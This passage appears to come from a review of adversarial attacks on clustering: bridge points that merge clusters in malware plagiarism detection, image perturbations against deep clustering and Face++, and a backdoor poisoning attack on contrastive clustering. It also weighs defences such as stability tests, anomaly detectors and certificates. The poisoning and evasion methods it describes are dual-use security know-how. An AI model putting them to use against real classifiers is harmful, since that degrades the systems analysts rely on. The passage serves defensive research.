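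The defender's guess at the number of merges didn't have to be accurate. Crussell and Kegelmeyer report near-perfect recovery after training on as few as five merges, while the test set had up to about 100. The defence worked as long as the defender assumed fewer merges than there really were, so a defender who doesn't know whether an attack has happened should guess low.

The results were less stable when the attacker merged the clusters with the most original apps first. When many clusters had merged, removing the flagged apps restored accuracy less reliably.

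In all these tests, the defender trained the classifier on the same kind of attack it later faced. Crussell and Kegelmeyer did not test the more realistic case in which the defender doesn't know the attacker's merging order, leaving it for future work. The basic bridge is a chain of apps with one neighbour on each side, which probably makes it stand out in a dataset of tight clusters. An attacker might add extra copies of these apps, which would change the outlier measures and might stop the classifier from recognising the pattern. The plots show plagiarism-detection accuracy after the repair but not how many genuine apps the classifier removed.

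### Deep clustering

Attacks on deep clustering models are hard to detect because an attacker can change the model's output with alterations that barely change the image. Chhabra and colleagues trained a neural network to generate a small alteration for any given image. During training, they queried the clustering model for the probability that an image belonged to each cluster. They then tested two defences that don't need labels.

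The first was RUC, an add-on that retrains a clustering model to withstand altered images. On STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the attack reduced the model's normalised mutual information with the true classes from 0.78 to 0.25. The attack generally needed larger alterations against RUC than against the other models, but they were still small.

The second defence was an anomaly detector called SSD. In each trial, Chhabra and colleagues took 8,000 images and altered each with a probability of one half. On average over 100 trials, SSD detected 12% of the altered images on CIFAR-10, 19% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on STL-10. When they plotted the main directions of variation in the data, most altered images lay among the unaltered ones.

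They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. They couldn't see its cluster probabilities, so they used their own model to prepare the images. With ten photographs of each of 28 people, the attack reduced the service's score from about 0.97 to 0.62. They measured only the attack, without adding either defence to the service.

These attacks differ from poisoning because the clustering models were already trained and fixed. An altered image could end up in the wrong cluster, but it couldn't change the cluster of any other image. The low detection rates therefore don't show how hard it is to find bridge points, which have to sit in a gap between clusters and affect how other points are grouped. Face++ is closer to poisoning because it groups a whole album after the upload. But Chhabra and colleagues altered all 280 photographs, so the test can't show whether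 altered photographs would have changed the grouping of clean ones.

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, the attacker poisons the training data. A defender learns little by testing the finished model on clean images. When a tenth of the training images carried triggers, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean images from ImageNet-10 was 88.4%, compared with 89.5% for an unpoisoned model. On images with triggers, the poisoned model's accuracy fell to 73.3%.

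The paper's defence retrains the poisoned model to imitate a clean one, using a manually screened set of clean images about a tenth the size of the dataset. This raised accuracy on triggered images to 85.8%. But the clean model must be trained without any poisoned samples, and a defender who already has such a model could use it instead.

### Does an unstable clustering reveal a bridge?

If a merger depends on a few points, small random changes to the data should sometimes undo it. Analysts already measure this kind of stability when choosing the number of clusters. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, defines the instability of an algorithm as

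Instab(k, n) = E[ d(C(S), C(S′)) ]

where S and S′ are two random samples of n points from the same source, C(S) and C(S′) are their clusterings into k clusters, and d is a distance between clusterings. In practice, an analyst usually has only one dataset, so they cluster random subsamples or add random noise, then average the differences between the results.

A thin bridge should show up in this test. If each subsample keeps 80% of the points, both points of a two-point bridge remain in 64% of subsamples. The two dense clusters it connects would be merged in those subsamples and separate in the rest. But with five points at each location, the bridge remains in 99.9% of subsamples, and the merged cluster looks stable. If the clusters have 1,000 points each, those ten attack points are 0.5% of the data.

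A stable result can be wrong even without an attack. Von Luxburg gives the example of three clusters, two of which are closer to each other than to the third. If the user asks for two clusters, the best k-means solution joins the close pair every time. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) notes that stability alone can't detect when the number of clusters is too small, which is the error that merging produces.

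That paper also requires that no cluster have a stable division into smaller clusters. This could help against thick bridges. If a defender used k-means to split the merged cluster in two, repeated runs would probably keep finding the original clusters, because a few points in the gap hardly move the centres. The test would also flag real families with distinct subgroups. The paper doesn't present it as a defence against attackers.

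Stability is also a poor measure of whether a clean dataset is safe, because it averages over the effects of random changes, while an attacker looks for the most damaging change.

### Genuine samples between clusters

Real data can also contain points that connect clusters. A malware writer may reuse code from one family in another, and the resulting variant may behave partly like both. Guralnik and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine sample can join clusters, which is one reason to ignore changes at low heights.

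Measuring influence doesn't always separate such points from an attack. In the earlier example, two strings of 100 points have neighbours 1 apart, with three bridge points in the gap between them. With a cut at 1.5, removing any point inside the combined string breaks it in two. Removing the middle bridge point separates 10,201 pairs of the remaining points, and removing the last real point of the first string separates 10,197. A defender who removed every point with a score this high would delete real data along with the bridge.

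Even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly genuine samples, because attack points are rare. Suppose a collection of 10,000 samples contains 20 attack points, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine samples. It flags 18 attack points and about 100 genuine samples, so roughly 85% of the flagged samples are genuine. In malware analysis, the wrongly flagged samples may include the first examples of a new variant, which analysts particularly want to keep.

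A defender could reduce this harm by keeping flagged samples and assigning each one to its nearest cluster after the algorithm has grouped the rest. This would stop a detected bridge from merging clusters, though it could still split a real family that depends on a few intermediate variants. An analyst could also review the flagged samples, but human review has weaknesses too. *How to trick the Borg* studied 65 security analysts alongside a system based on DBSCAN and describes threats to both.

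### Certificates instead of detection

A certificate proves that no attack up to a given size can change a particular result, so the defender doesn't have to identify the attack points. For single linkage with a fixed cut, the formula for bridge length gives a simple certificate, because an attacker with fewer points than it takes to bridge the narrowest gap can't merge any clusters. But the defender needs clean data to measure the gaps.

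Recent research on certificates mostly concerns supervised learning. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) cites earlier certified defences such as bagging, which trains many models on random parts of the data and takes a vote on their predictions, so that a few poisoned samples can change only some of the votes. Cluster labels can change from one run to the next, so a similar defence for clustering would have to use votes on something other than labels, such as whether two points belong together.

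Zheng and Li checked numerically how far they could move some points before convex clustering gave a different result. They used one feature of 100 flowers from the Iris dataset and shifted five of the flowers by the same amount. The clusters stayed the same for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster, including at least one they hadn't shifted. The test covers only those five flowers moving together, so shifting different flowers might change the clusters after a much smaller shift.

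*Robustness Guarantees for Density Clustering* (Jiang et al., 2019) instead proves guarantees for a simple modification of DBSCAN when the data may contain adversarial points. The defender doesn't have to decide which points are genuine, but does have to replace the clustering algorithm.
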